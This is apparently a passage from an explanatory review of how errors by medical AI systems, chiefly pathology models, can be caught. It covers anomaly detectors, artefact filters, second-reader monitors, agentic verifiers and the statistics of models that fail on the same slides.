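The missing test matters for the claim that AI could handle part of the workload. In LMU's *AI in medicine*, Frederick Klauschen, one of the senior researchers, says AI could automatically diagnose "around a quarter to a third of cases". This roughly matches the share of biopsies the detector cleared at a 100% catch rate, which was 36% for the stomach and 22% for the colon without the two unrecognised conditions. With those conditions included, the colon figure falls to 4%. A second model would still have to diagnose the cleared biopsies, deciding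 whether the tissue is healthy or has, for example, chronic gastritis, and its errors would reach the patient's record without a pathologist seeing them.

### Follow-ups since 2024

Later work has tried to give detectors more knowledge of disease. *Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a detector that draws on descriptions of both normal and abnormal tissue. It can attach a text description to a flagged image, which would give the pathologist more information than an alert alone. Li (2026), in *PatchLens*, returns to stomach and bowel slides and reports that the system highlights cancerous tissue while mostly ignoring normal tissue and blood. This claim is based on looking at examples, so it doesn't include a detection rate.

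A larger test comes from Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*. Their detector, ZIO, needs only the names of the diagnoses a classifier knows and one example slide of each. A foundation model that handles both images and text turns the name and the example into two lists of features. ZIO averages them into a prototype for that diagnosis:

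w = norm(0.5 × example + 0.5 × name)

where "norm" rescales the result to length 1. ZIO then compares a new slide with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity. If even the best match is poor, it flags the slide.

The researchers tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides. In most tests, the known diagnoses were the two lung cancers that TRUECAM distinguishes. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, ZIO caught about 94% of colon cancers in one collection, 81% of pancreatic cancers, 75% of breast cancers and 62% of cancers of the uterine lining. These are averages over 30 random choices of example slides. The results varied considerably with the choice, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for breast cancers, so a hospital that picked a poor example could have a much weaker detector.

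Rare cancers in the same organ were harder to detect than tissue without cancer. Given one common and one rare lung cancer, ZIO ranked the rare one as less familiar 87% of the time, compared with about 97% for lung tissue without cancer. The best rival method in that comparison reached 80% on the rare cancers. Kahya and colleagues also gave ZIO seven rare brain tumour types as known diagnoses and asked it to flag 118 other types. It ranked the slides correctly 92.6% of the time. Despite this high score, it caught only 72% of the unfamiliar tumours at a 5% false-alarm rate.

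Kahya and colleagues, like Dippel's group, measured how well the detector identifies unfamiliar slides. They did not measure how many of a diagnostic model's errors the detector would catch in a normal mix of cases, where many errors involve diseases the model was taught.

### Rejecting blurred and damaged tissue

A slide can also be unfamiliar because of a fold, a pen mark or poor focus. Quality filters check for these faults and can run before any diagnostic model. *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) describes a free tool that finds the tissue on a slide and then marks air bubbles, slide edges, blur, pen marks, folds, foreign objects and dark spots, usually in less than a minute. In the researchers' tests, it marked these faults more accurately than HistoQC, an older tool that doesn't use deep learning.

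Weng and colleagues provide direct evidence that filtering can prevent a diagnostic model's errors. They ran two cancer detection models on regions of benign tissue. Artefacts caused false tumour detections in 7 of 33 colorectal regions and 18 of 105 lung regions. Masking the damaged areas with GrandQC eliminated all of these false detections.

Dippel and colleagues' detector still needs a test like this one, which counts another model's errors before and after the check. But this test used selected regions, so it doesn't show how much the error rate would fall across a laboratory's whole slides. A later study, *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, examined whether the tool is practical in a busy biopsy laboratory but did not retest its accuracy.

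Masking prevents a false answer but can't recover the tissue that the damage hides. If a fold covers a small tumour, masking leaves both out of the model's input. Weng and colleagues suggest asking a pathologist to review slides with large damaged areas.

A quality filter would also miss most rare diseases, because a rare tumour can be perfectly cut, stained and scanned. But using the filter to remove damaged areas first might reduce the anomaly detector's false alarms. In the Berlin test, those areas tended to get higher anomaly scores than common tissue, though lower than real anomalies.

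Running the artefact filter before the anomaly detector carries a risk with melanoma. GrandQC sometimes misclassifies the dark pigment in these tumours as an air bubble, even after the developers added melanoma slides to its training data. Metastatic melanoma is one of the rare cancers in Dippel and colleagues' test. If GrandQC masked a pigmented metastasis in a stomach biopsy, the anomaly detector would not analyse it. Weng and colleagues' remedy is to ignore air-bubble marks in such cases, but a laboratory won't know in advance which stomach biopsies contain melanoma. It would be safer to run the anomaly detector on the unmasked slide as well.

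## Auditing a finished diagnosis or written report

A model can also misdiagnose or misdescribe a clean slide of a common disease. An outside model that reads the same image can catch such errors when its answer differs. Two radiology studies test this design. One checks written reports on chest X-rays, and the other checks a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. Their error rates do not apply to tissue slides, but a pathology laboratory could use the same decision rules.

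### Comparing a report with a second reading of the X-ray

Warr, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Control for Radiology Report Generation Models via Auxiliary Auditing Components*, trained a model called GenX to write chest X-ray reports, then built a check for five findings. For each finding, a text classifier called CheXbert determines whether the report describes it as present. A separate image classifier examines the X-ray and gives its own answer with a confidence p. The report passes for that finding if

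C_T = C_I and p ≥ t

where C_T is the answer in the report, C_I is the classifier's answer and t is a confidence threshold. If the report fails, it goes to a radiologist.

The data came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 228,000 X-ray studies, and the test covered 2,607 reports. Warr and colleagues scored the reports by F1, which combines the share of real findings that the reports mention with the share of mentioned findings that are real. A perfect score is 100. The percentages in brackets show the share of reports that passed.

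| Finding | All reports | Passed, no confidence threshold | Passed, confidence at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 63.8 | 74.7 (80%) | 83.5 (57%) |
| Enlarged heart | 66.8 | 73.7 (78%) | 81.3 (34%) |
| Fluid in the lungs | 55.6 | 64.6 (80%) | 74.1 (45%) |
| Partly collapsed lung | 42.2 | 52.6 (72%) | 51.7 (30%) |
| Consolidation | 5.6 | 5.8 (76%) | 1.6 (65%) |

For four of the five findings, the reports that passed the check were better than the full set. But Warr and colleagues do not report how many of the withheld reports were wrong, so the catch rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. They also did not test how the check performs when a disease becomes rarer or more common.

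Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, suggests what can go wrong when both models detect a finding poorly. Suppose 50 X-rays show consolidation, the reports miss it in 48, and the classifier misses it in 35. Both models then miss it in at least 33 of the same X-rays, and those reports pass the check because the two outputs agree. Raising the confidence threshold does not help if the classifier is wrong with high confidence.

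If the checker is weak, the reports it accepts can be worse on average than the full set. When the researchers replaced the five separate classifiers with one larger network trained on 14 labels, the reports that passed had an average F1 of 42.3, compared with 46.8 for all reports. The larger network was less accurate than the separate classifiers on all five findings.

Warr and colleagues reason that if the two models make independent errors, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. If each model had an error rate of 20%, both would be wrong on 4 reports in 100 and both right on 64, so they would agree on 68, and about 6% of those would be wrong. But GenX and the classifiers learned from the same collection of X-rays, so their errors are probably not independent. If half of each model's errors fell on the same X-rays, they would agree on 80 reports, of which 10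 (12.5%) would be wrong.

### Five models check a commercial detector

Hospitals often cannot inspect or retrain the AI products they buy. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* notes that radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, and that many run with little monitoring. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for such products, an ensembled monitoring model that needs only the brain scan and the product's result. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025, according to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*.

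The monitor consists of five image networks of different designs, which the researchers trained on 18,370 public head CT scans. Each network independently classifies a scan as showing a bleed or not, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial detector. It flags a reported bleed when two or fewer networks agree, and a report of no bleed only when all five disagree. Unanimous agreement is meant to give the radiologist more confidence in the detector.

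Fang and colleagues tested this on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. According to the preprint's counts, the detector missed 532 bleeds and reported 60 that were not there. The published accuracy gains imply that the monitor flagged about 19% of the missed bleeds and 32% of the false alarms. It also flagged about 1.6% of correct "no bleed" verdicts and 5% of correct "bleed" verdicts.

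The monitor's catch rate for missed bleeds is low because its rule is strict. If disagreement from a single network were enough to raise a flag, the monitor would catch 415 of the 532 missed bleeds (78%), but it would also flag 697 of the 1,544 correct "no bleed" verdicts (45%).

The researchers resampled the scans to estimate results for hospitals where bleeds are less common. The following approximate counts for 10,000 scans come from their published rates.

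| Scans with a bleed | Missed bleeds | Of these, flagged | Correct "no bleed" verdicts flagged | False bleeds | Of these, flagged | Correct "bleed" verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,214 | 229 | 110 | 262 | 84 | 89 |
| 15% | 607 | 115 | 130 | 318 | 98 | 45 |
| 5% | 202 | 38 | 140 | 355 | 113 | 14 |

As bleeds become rarer, the detector has fewer to miss, so the share of flagged "no bleed" verdicts that are wrong falls from 68% to 21%. Flags on "bleed" verdicts become more reliable because more of those verdicts are false, and the share of these flags that are correct rises from 49% to 89%.

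Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on "no bleed" verdicts were worthwhile only at 30% prevalence. They compared the relative gain in accuracy with the percentage of false alarms, which gives a missed bleed no extra weight. At 5% prevalence, a hospital would review fewer than four correct verdicts for each missed bleed it found, which many hospitals might accept. The calculation also assumes that radiologists correct every flagged error.

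Unanimous agreement on a wrong verdict is the greater danger. All five networks agreed with the detector on 138 of its 592 errors, including 117 missed bleeds. Most of these errors involved extremely small bleeds or changes that closely resembled a bleed. The monitor's guidance to radiologists was to have more confidence in these verdicts. In the test, 12% of the unanimous "no bleed" verdicts were wrong. At 5% prevalence, the figure would be about 0.9%, although the same share of bleeds would be missed.

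The company that makes the commercial detector does not disclose its training data, so the detector may have been trained on the same public scans as the monitor. The researchers also tested an open-source detector, which they retrained on half of the public scans while training the monitor on the other half. The results were similar.

Building such a monitor for pathology would take a lot of labelled data. In the Stanford study, error detection improved with more scans, up to about 10,000, and generally improved with more networks, up to four or five. A laboratory could collect that many slides for a common yes-or-no question, such as whether a prostate biopsy contains cancer, but not for each of the rare diseases in the Berlin study.

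### How often pathology assistants make mistakes

A model that answers open questions about tissue can make many more kinds of errors than a bleed detector. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI assistants from 2025 on 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses. Two were general models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third was PathChat+, a pathology model. Newer general models have since been released, so current error rates may be lower.

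For each question, pathologists selected up to four regions of each slide and gave them to the assistants with a low-resolution overview. The task was easier than routine diagnosis because the assistants did not have to search a whole-slide image for a tumour, but harder because they got little or no clinical history.

Among the 224 growths that the researchers asked the assistants to classify, 158 were malignant and 56 benign, as the published percentages imply.

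| Assistant | Malignant growths called benign | Benign growths called malignant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9% | 19.6% |
| PathChat+ | 10.8% | 16.1% |

GPT-5 would have reported about one in three cancers as benign. On a multiple-choice question written for each case, however, the three assistants had similar accuracy, between 74.3% and 77.7%.

GPT-5 and Gemini tend to err in opposite directions, so comparing their answers could help catch mistakes. GPT-5 called 53 cancers benign and Gemini called 14 benign. Even if GPT-5 missed all 14 of the cancers Gemini missed, a laboratory that flagged every disagreement between them would catch at least 39 of GPT-5's 53 missed cancers (74%). GPT-5 might not catch any of Gemini's missed cancers, because it may have missed the same 14. Lems and colleagues did not test the assistants as checkers, and Gemini's tendency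 to call benign growths malignant would cause false alarms.

PathChat+ came closest to the pathologists. It showed no statistically significant difference from subspecialty experts on four of the six tasks, compared with two for Gemini and one for GPT-5. At most 115 cases had expert readings, which is too few to establish that PathChat+ was as good as the experts. It also never classified a growth as in situ (abnormal cells that have not yet invaded surrounding tissue) or as uncertain, so it got all ten such cases wrong. Pathologists used these intermediate categories when they were unsure.

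The test also measured whether an early mistake affects later answers. Each assistant answered a case's questions in order with its earlier answers in view, and in another version answered each question separately. Most measures did not differ significantly between the two versions. GPT-5 and Gemini did better on the multiple-choice question when they answered it separately, but PathChat+ did better when it could see the earlier conversation.

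In one case, GPT-5 and Gemini both misdiagnosed an actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. When a later question did not fit their diagnosis, they declined to answer it. A pathologist might have reconsidered the diagnosis instead. Lems and colleagues call their interpretation exploratory, and one case is weak evidence that early errors usually persist. But it is a reason to test whether a checker that receives the first model's full conversation repeats the error, because its input would also include the wrong diagnosis.

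### Three verifying agents

Several research groups have built the check into the system that writes the answer. These systems use agents, which are AI models with assigned roles and access to particular tools or documents. *WSI-Agents* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has several slide-reading models answer the same question, and three verifying agents then score the answers.

The logic agent breaks an answer into claims, looks for contradictions and judges whether the stated evidence supports each claim. The fact agent compares the claims with pathology websites and textbooks. The consensus agent compares the cancer type with the results of three slide classifiers, TITAN, CONCH and PRISM, which all date from 2024. It computes

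score = A × B

where A is the share of classifiers that agree with the answer, and B is the share of classifier pairs that agree with each other. Suppose the answer is adenocarcinoma. If all three classifiers agree, the score is 1. If two agree and the third names another cancer, A is 2/3, B is 1/3 and the score is only 0.22. The score therefore falls sharply with any disagreement among the classifiers, even when most of them support the answer.

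The system adds the three agents' scores, weighted by importance, and selects the answer with the highest total. Other agents then discuss a summary and revise it until more than half of them approve. The procedure has no step for withholding an answer, so the system selects a draft even if all of them are wrong.

In one published example, three slide-reading models working alone called a poorly differentiated adenocarcinoma, a cancer that forms glands, a seminoma, a squamous cell carcinoma and a urothelial carcinoma. *WSI-Agents* correctly identified it as an adenocarcinoma. It cited the glands and the absence of two features that would suggest squamous cancer, keratin and bridges between cells.

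The system draws its drafts from a pool of five models, made up of the three mistaken ones and two report generators. The correct cancer type may therefore have come from the classifiers instead of a draft, but Lyu and colleagues do not show the agents' scores for this slide. The final answer also cited the absence of cancer in blood and lymph vessels as a reason to prefer adenocarcinoma. This is poor evidence because all four cancers can spread into vessels, but none of the verifying agents removed it.

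Lyu and colleagues measured what each agent contributes by removing agents one at a time. The scores, from 0 to 1, show how well the answers matched the claims in the reference.

| Version | Diagnosis questions | Written reports |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.714 | 0.440 |
| Without the logic agent | 0.648 | 0.424 |
| Without the fact agent | 0.647 | 0.431 |
| Without the consensus agent | 0.644 | 0.418 |

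Each verifier improved the diagnosis score by about seven points, but the report score by only one or two. Surprisingly, removing the one verifier that uses the slide lowered the scores barely more than removing one that reads only text. The researchers never removed all three together, so the total effect of verification is unknown. Even with every agent running, the written reports scored only 0.440.

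### A breast cancer diagnosis sent back twice

*PathLoop* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the steps of a revision in more detail. The system combines slides with molecular data from the tumour, which help it choose tiles to examine. GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, plans the work, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model from 2025, describes the tiles and writes the report. A judgment agent compares the draft with Pathology-Wiki, a reference library with 43 pages on cancer types. Each page lists a disease's essential features, microscopic appearance and the diagnoses pathologists might confuse with it.

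In the published case, the system narrowed a breast cancer slide to eight suspicious tiles and drafted the diagnosis "desmoplastic breast carcinoma". Desmoplasia is dense, scar-like tissue that grows around a tumour. An automatic visual consistency test passed the draft with a score of 0.836. The judgment agent then compared the text with the library, found too little support for desmoplasia and the formation of small tubes, and rejected the draft.

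The system examined the tiles again at 20 times magnification. Visual consistency fell to 0.751, and the judgment agent rejected the diagnosis a second time. The system then combined the image evidence with the molecular data and matched the case to invasive ductal carcinoma with a confidence of 0.80. Its final diagnosis was "invasive ductal carcinoma with desmoplastic features".

Li and colleagues present this as a successful correction. The new diagnosis is more standard, because invasive ductal carcinoma is the most common type of breast cancer. But it keeps desmoplasia, one of the two features that the judgment agent had found poorly supported. Checking against a library could also push unusual tumours towards the diagnoses that the library describes, and one case is not enough to tell how often that happens.

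The researchers tested the system without Pathology-Wiki, but they measured survival prediction instead of diagnosis. They scored the predictions by the share of patient pairs in which the system gave the higher risk to the patient who died sooner, so 0.5 is chance. Without Pathology-Wiki, the score on breast cancers fell from 0.735 to 0.648. This is a large drop, but it does not show how many wrong diagnoses the judgment agent caught. Pathology-Wiki also draws partly on reports from TCGA, the collection that supplied the test slides. If these include reports on test patients, they could inflate the result.

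*WSI-Agents*, *PathLoop* and *QCAgent* do not report a catch rate for dangerous errors, such as cancers labelled benign in a draft. This rate cannot be worked out from accuracy with and without a verifier. Suppose a verifier corrects 50 wrong drafts in 1,000 and makes 20 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by three percentage points, but it would rise by the same amount if the verifier corrected 30 and made no new errors. To measure the catch rate, researchers would need to save every draft, have pathologists mark the dangerous errors, and count how many the verifier rejected.

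### Returning to the tissue

A checker that reads only text can still catch some fabricated findings. Moonemans and colleagues asked their assistant, ANTONI-α, which immune cells had entered a tumour on an H&E slide. The assistant described mostly CD4 T cells with some CD8 T cells, two types that H&E cannot distinguish. A checker could reject that claim without seeing the slide by applying a rule about which cell types each stain can distinguish.

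*Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* uses Sentence-BERT, a model that compares the meaning of texts, to estimate confidence in a report by comparing it with retrieved text. A report that describes the wrong cancer in standard terms could still score well, as could a typical report that belongs to another patient.

*PathLoop*'s judgment agent has the same weakness, because the system re-examines the tissue only if the agent rejects the text. When the agent's language model is unavailable, it uses a simpler rule that gives each library page six points if the draft contains the disease's name, two if it contains the organ and one for each other shared term. The draft passes if the best page scores high enough and no other disease of that organ scores nearly as high, so a confident, well-worded misdiagnosis would pass.

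*QCAgent* searches the slide for evidence missing from the report. PRISM writes the first draft of a report on a stomach cancer, Patho-R1 (2025) describes selected tiles, and Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) audits the result against a checklist. If the draft omits invasion of blood or lymph vessels, the auditing model writes a search query for it. CONCH finds the three tiles that best match the query, Patho-R1 describes them, and the auditing model revises the report. This can happen up to three times.

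The search always returns the closest tiles, even if none shows invasion. Patho-R1 must then recognise that invasion is absent from tiles selected for their resemblance to it. The system is instructed not to invent facts and to list as missing anything it can't verify. In one case it followed these instructions too cautiously, reporting vessel and nerve invasion as undetermined when the hospital's report described both as present.

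In another case, the loop made the report more complete by adding that the surgical margins were free of tumour, which the reference report did not mention. Clear margins suggest that the surgeon removed the whole tumour, so a false claim could affect further treatment.

The main clinical measure in *QCAgent* does not penalise this, because it is the share of important items that a report covers. On the public stomach cancer slides, that share rose from 32% in PRISM's drafts to 63% after revision. In a smaller test on 100 slides, it was 67% for the full system and 73% without Patho-R1, the model that describes the tissue, so a system can cover more items while examining less evidence.

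The examples include three stomach cancers that PRISM had described as cancers of the colon, the ovary and fallopian tube, and the lung. The final reports correctly placed all three in the stomach. But the system's rules let information about the dataset override the first draft, so the system may have corrected the organ without recognising stomach tissue.

### Checking with the same model

Even a system that returns to the tissue may use the model that misread it the first time. *PathoSage* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about single tiles. GPT-5.4, another 2026 OpenAI model, chooses the tools, which include a cell counter, a tissue classifier and a pathology language model. It assesses each kind of tool in a new conversation that contains the tile, the question, textbook material and that tool's results. It also writes the final answer in a new conversation, to reduce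 the influence of the order in which it collected the evidence.

| System | Model that reads the tissue for the draft | What happens at the check |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Several slide-reading language models | Three separate classifiers check the cancer type |
| *QCAgent* | PRISM and Patho-R1 | Patho-R1 reads further tiles |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | A text check comes first, and the same system re-examines the slide if the draft fails |
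| *PathoSage* | GPT-5.4 and specialist tools | GPT-5.4 examines the same tile again |

A new conversation removes the earlier answers but does not correct the model's systematic errors. Without the tools, GPT-5.4 answered 70.8% of the questions correctly on PathMMU, a large test of pathology images. The specialist tools can supply evidence that GPT-5.4 misses, but GPT-5.4 also judges whether that evidence is reliable. Using separate models gives more protection against repeated errors, although language models from different developers can make the same errors. In *WSI-Agents*, TITAN and CONCH come from the same research group, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated classifiers.

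*PathoSage* also has an optional record of how reliable each tool has been, which uses the correct answers to past questions. A tool's reliability is

θ = α / (α + β)

where α and β both start at 1. After a correct final answer, α rises for the tools that GPT-5.4 had agreed with. After a wrong one, β rises for the tools it had disagreed with.

This can lower a tool's reliability score for a correct result. Suppose a classifier correctly reports cancer, GPT-5.4 disagrees, and the final answer is benign. If disagreement counts as 0 and the result was highly relevant, β rises from 1 to 2 and the classifier's reliability score falls from 50% to 33%. *PathoSage* will then give the classifier's result less weight the next time the classifier detects a similar cancer.

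## How often pathology models make the same mistake, and why

A second model reading the same slide helps only if the two models fail on different slides. Warr and colleagues multiply the two error rates to get the chance that both models are wrong, but this works only if the slides the first model misreads are no harder than average for the second. The little pathology data available suggests that those slides are much harder.

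### The joint-failure formula

If p₁ is the first model's error rate and p₂ is the checker's, then

P(both wrong) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov

Cov is the covariance between the two models' errors. It is positive if the errors tend to fall on the same slides, zero if the errors are unrelated, and negative if each model tends to be right where the other is wrong.

This way of analysing joint failure comes from software engineering. Builders of safety-critical systems sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why the versions would often fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions then both fail with probability

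E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the product of the two error rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even teams that never communicate will usually write programs with overlapping failures. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recount how Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together substantially more often than independent ones would have.

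Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods. An input can be hard for one method and easy for the other, so the covariance of the two methods' difficulty functions replaces the variance. Since a covariance can be negative, two well-chosen methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two models each misread 50 of 1,000 slides. In the last two rows of the following table, 100 slides are hard for each model, which misreads 41% of them and 1% of the rest.

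| Which slides are hard | Slides both misread | First model's errors that the checker reads correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All slides are equally hard | 2.5 | 95% |
| The same 100 are hard for both models | 17 | 66% |
| A different 100 are hard for each model | 0.9 | 98% |

The models have the same accuracy in every row, so a hospital could not tell from accuracy alone which row applied to its models. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the last column is the checker's catch rate. With more than two possible answers, the catch rate can be higher, because two models that are both wrong may still give different answers.

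### Three prostate models on the same slides

Few pathology papers list errors slide by slide, which is necessary to measure how often models make the same mistake. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) do so in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*. They collected 339 biopsy slides from 185 patients at a private hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, and ran three models that detect and grade prostate cancer. One, a task-specific model, learned its image features from prostate biopsies. The other two use features from UNI and Virchow2, foundation models trained on North American slides.

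Two pathologists independently graded 337 of the slides. The researchers counted a significant error when a model put a slide in grade group 2 or higher (on a scale of 1 to 5) that both pathologists had graded benign, or classified a slide as benign that both had put in grade group 2 or higher. The task-specific model made 5 such errors, the Virchow2-based model 7 and the UNI-based model 16.

If the errors had been independent, at least two models would have been expected to err together on about 0.7 slides. The slide-by-slide list shows eight such slides. All three models erred on four of them, compared with an expected 0.005. The UNI-based model made every error that either of the others made.

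Muhammad Ali and colleagues count nine slides with at least two errors, but one does not meet their own definition. On that slide, the UNI-based model reported a Gleason score of 3+4 (grade group 2), while the other two models reported 3+3 (grade group 1), which is too low to count as an error.

Some of the overlap is expected because the errors were concentrated among the benign slides. Both pathologists had called 15 of the 16 misread slides benign, and there were at most 164 benign slides. The slide labels also suggest that two of the eight shared errors came from the same patient, whose slides are likely to have similar problems. But the overlap is still far greater than chance would explain. If the models' false cancers had fallen at random among the benign slides, about one slide would have had two or more, but seven did.

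The same list shows how well each model could check another. A laboratory could flag a slide whenever two models disagree about whether it contains cancer.

| First model | Its significant errors | Checker | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 5 | UNI-based | 0 |
| Task-specific | 5 | Virchow2-based | 1 |
| Virchow2-based | 7 | UNI-based | 0 |
| Virchow2-based | 7 | Task-specific | 3 |
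| UNI-based | 16 | Virchow2-based | 8 |
| UNI-based | 16 | Task-specific | 10 |

If the pathologists were right, the UNI-based model would be useless as a checker for the other two, although it found 98% of the cancers that the first pathologist reported. With so few errors to test on, however, a checker that caught none of five could still have a true catch rate as high as about 50%. Another group could calculate the false-alarm rates from the models' predictions for every slide, which the researchers are releasing with the article.

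### When the models may have been right

The table counts errors on the assumption that the two pathologists were right. A third pathologist, a urological specialist from Norway, examined the nine slides without seeing the earlier grades or the AI results. He diagnosed high-grade cancer on seven of the eight slides with shared errors, as at least two of the models had. The two pathologists in Iraq had called all seven benign.

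On the eighth slide, all three models reported benign tissue, but all three pathologists saw high-grade cancer. This is the study's clearest case of a shared failure, and comparing the models with one another would not have revealed it.

A wrong reference diagnosis makes every correct model appear to fail on the same slide. This adds to the covariance even if the models' real mistakes are unrelated. One of the first two pathologists found cancer on 175 slides and the other on 128, so the reference could easily be wrong on some slides.

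According to Muhammad Ali and colleagues, the third pathologist's readings resolved 4 of the task-specific model's 5 errors on these slides, 6 of the Virchow2-based model's 7, and 8 of the UNI-based model's 9. But his readings also create new errors. If he was right, the task-specific model missed cancer on three of the seven disputed slides, which it had called benign, and the Virchow2-based model did the same on one.

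| Significant errors on the nine slides | First two pathologists as reference | Third pathologist as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 5 | 4 |
| Virchow2-based | 7 | 2 |
| UNI-based | 9 | 1 |
| Slides with errors from at least two models | 8 | 1 |

This reverses the models' ranking. The UNI-based model goes from worst of the three to best on these slides, and its disagreements with the task-specific model become useful warnings of missed cancer.

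The third reading does not settle who was right, because the pathologist wanted immunohistochemistry to confirm all nine diagnoses. He described four slides as thickly cut and overstained, and found it hard to see the detail of the cell nuclei on the others. The main difficulty was telling scattered cancer cells from inflammation, which he called "more or less a coin-toss decision" on one slide.

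The researchers also chose the slides for this review in a way that favours the models. They included only slides that they counted as errors for at least two models, which left out seven counted as errors for the UNI-based model alone. That model had given all seven the highest possible Gleason score, 5+5, while both pathologists had called them benign. Two of the seven appear to come from patients whose other slide contained cancer, according to the reviewer, so some of these errors may also have been cancers that the pathologists missed. The reviewer also graded a random sample of 59 slides for another part of the study, but most of the slides on which the models and both pathologists agreed had no third reading, so everyone could have made the same mistake on some of them.

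If two models agree with each other but not with the pathologist, that could be a good reason for a laboratory to order immunohistochemistry. The result would help show whether the models share an error or the pathologist missed something.

### Shared training slides and labels

The three prostate models differ only in the part that turns each image tile into features. All three learned to grade cancer from the same 51,247 biopsy slides from Sweden and Norway. They use the same software to find tissue, the same tile size and the same type of network to combine the tiles. Each model is an ensemble of ten networks that vote on the grade, but this voting did not prevent their mistakes from overlapping.

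All three models could learn the same mistake if the training labels often described a certain pattern of pale, scattered cancer cells as inflammation. The third pathologist relied mainly on cells with pale cytoplasm to diagnose the cancer that all three models missed. But the slide was also thick and overstained, which may have been enough to cause the error. Testing a model trained on different slides, labeled by different pathologists, would help distinguish between the two explanations. If that model also missed the cancer, the slide itself would be the more likely cause.

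Other systems share even more. Copies of a staining model that differ only in their random starting values can produce similar hallucinations, and AQuA checks virtual stains with a network of the same design as those that produced them. Companies can also build separate products on the same foundation model, which makes the link harder to see. The foundation model UNI provides features for this prostate model, for some versions of TRUECAM and for *UNIStainNet*. A hospital that bought a diagnostic model from one company and a checker from another might not know that both use UNI.

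### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Using two foundation models may not be enough either, because they can have the same weakness. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which gives their slides a recognisable look. A foundation model learns from unlabelled images and isn't explicitly trained to ignore these differences.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly the models represent them. They took 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

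R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

R is a ratio of neighbour counts, each summed over all tiles before dividing. An R below 1 means that the features group tiles by hospital more than by disease. Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A simple classifier using UNI's features identified the cancer type for 71% of tiles and the medical centre for 96%. With Phikon-v2's features, the figures were 83% and 99%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. The researchers chose tiles of ordinary-looking tissue, and some may not have contained enough information to identify the cancer, whereas a whole slide contains much more.

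De Jong and colleagues also traced wrong answers back to the hospital. They used a classifier that gives each tile the most common diagnosis among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. With five hospitals, about 20% would come from the tile's own hospital by chance, but for Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

The researchers then tried logistic regression, which can learn to give less weight to features that reflect which hospital a tile came from. It still tended to fail on the tiles that the nearest-neighbour method got wrong because of the hospital. This is fairly direct evidence that two classifiers built on the same features can fail on the same tiles, although the researchers did not report a joint error rate.

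A larger study, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), confirmed the problem. It tested 20 foundation models on PathoROB, a new benchmark with tiles from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all of them. *Nature Communications* published the final version in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, accuracy in identifying a tile's hospital ranged from 88% to 98%. In one example, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

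Two products built on different foundation models could easily make the same mistake. Suppose two developers train on the same slides, with mostly benign tissue from hospital A and mostly cancers from hospital B. One developer uses UNI and the other uses Phikon-v2. Both foundation models strongly encode which hospital a slide came from, so both products could learn to treat hospital A's staining as a sign of benign tissue and miss the same cancer from that hospital. Kömen and colleagues studied the foundation models one at a time, so how often this happens remains unknown.

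The Erbil study is a reason not to overstate the danger. Its models learned grading only from Scandinavian slides, yet found 97% to 99% of the cancers that the first pathologist reported in Iraq. When Muhammad Ali and colleagues scanned the same slides on three scanners, most predictions stayed the same. A model's features can strongly reflect which hospital a slide came from without determining the final diagnosis, perhaps because training on many labelled slides teaches the classifier to rely on other features.

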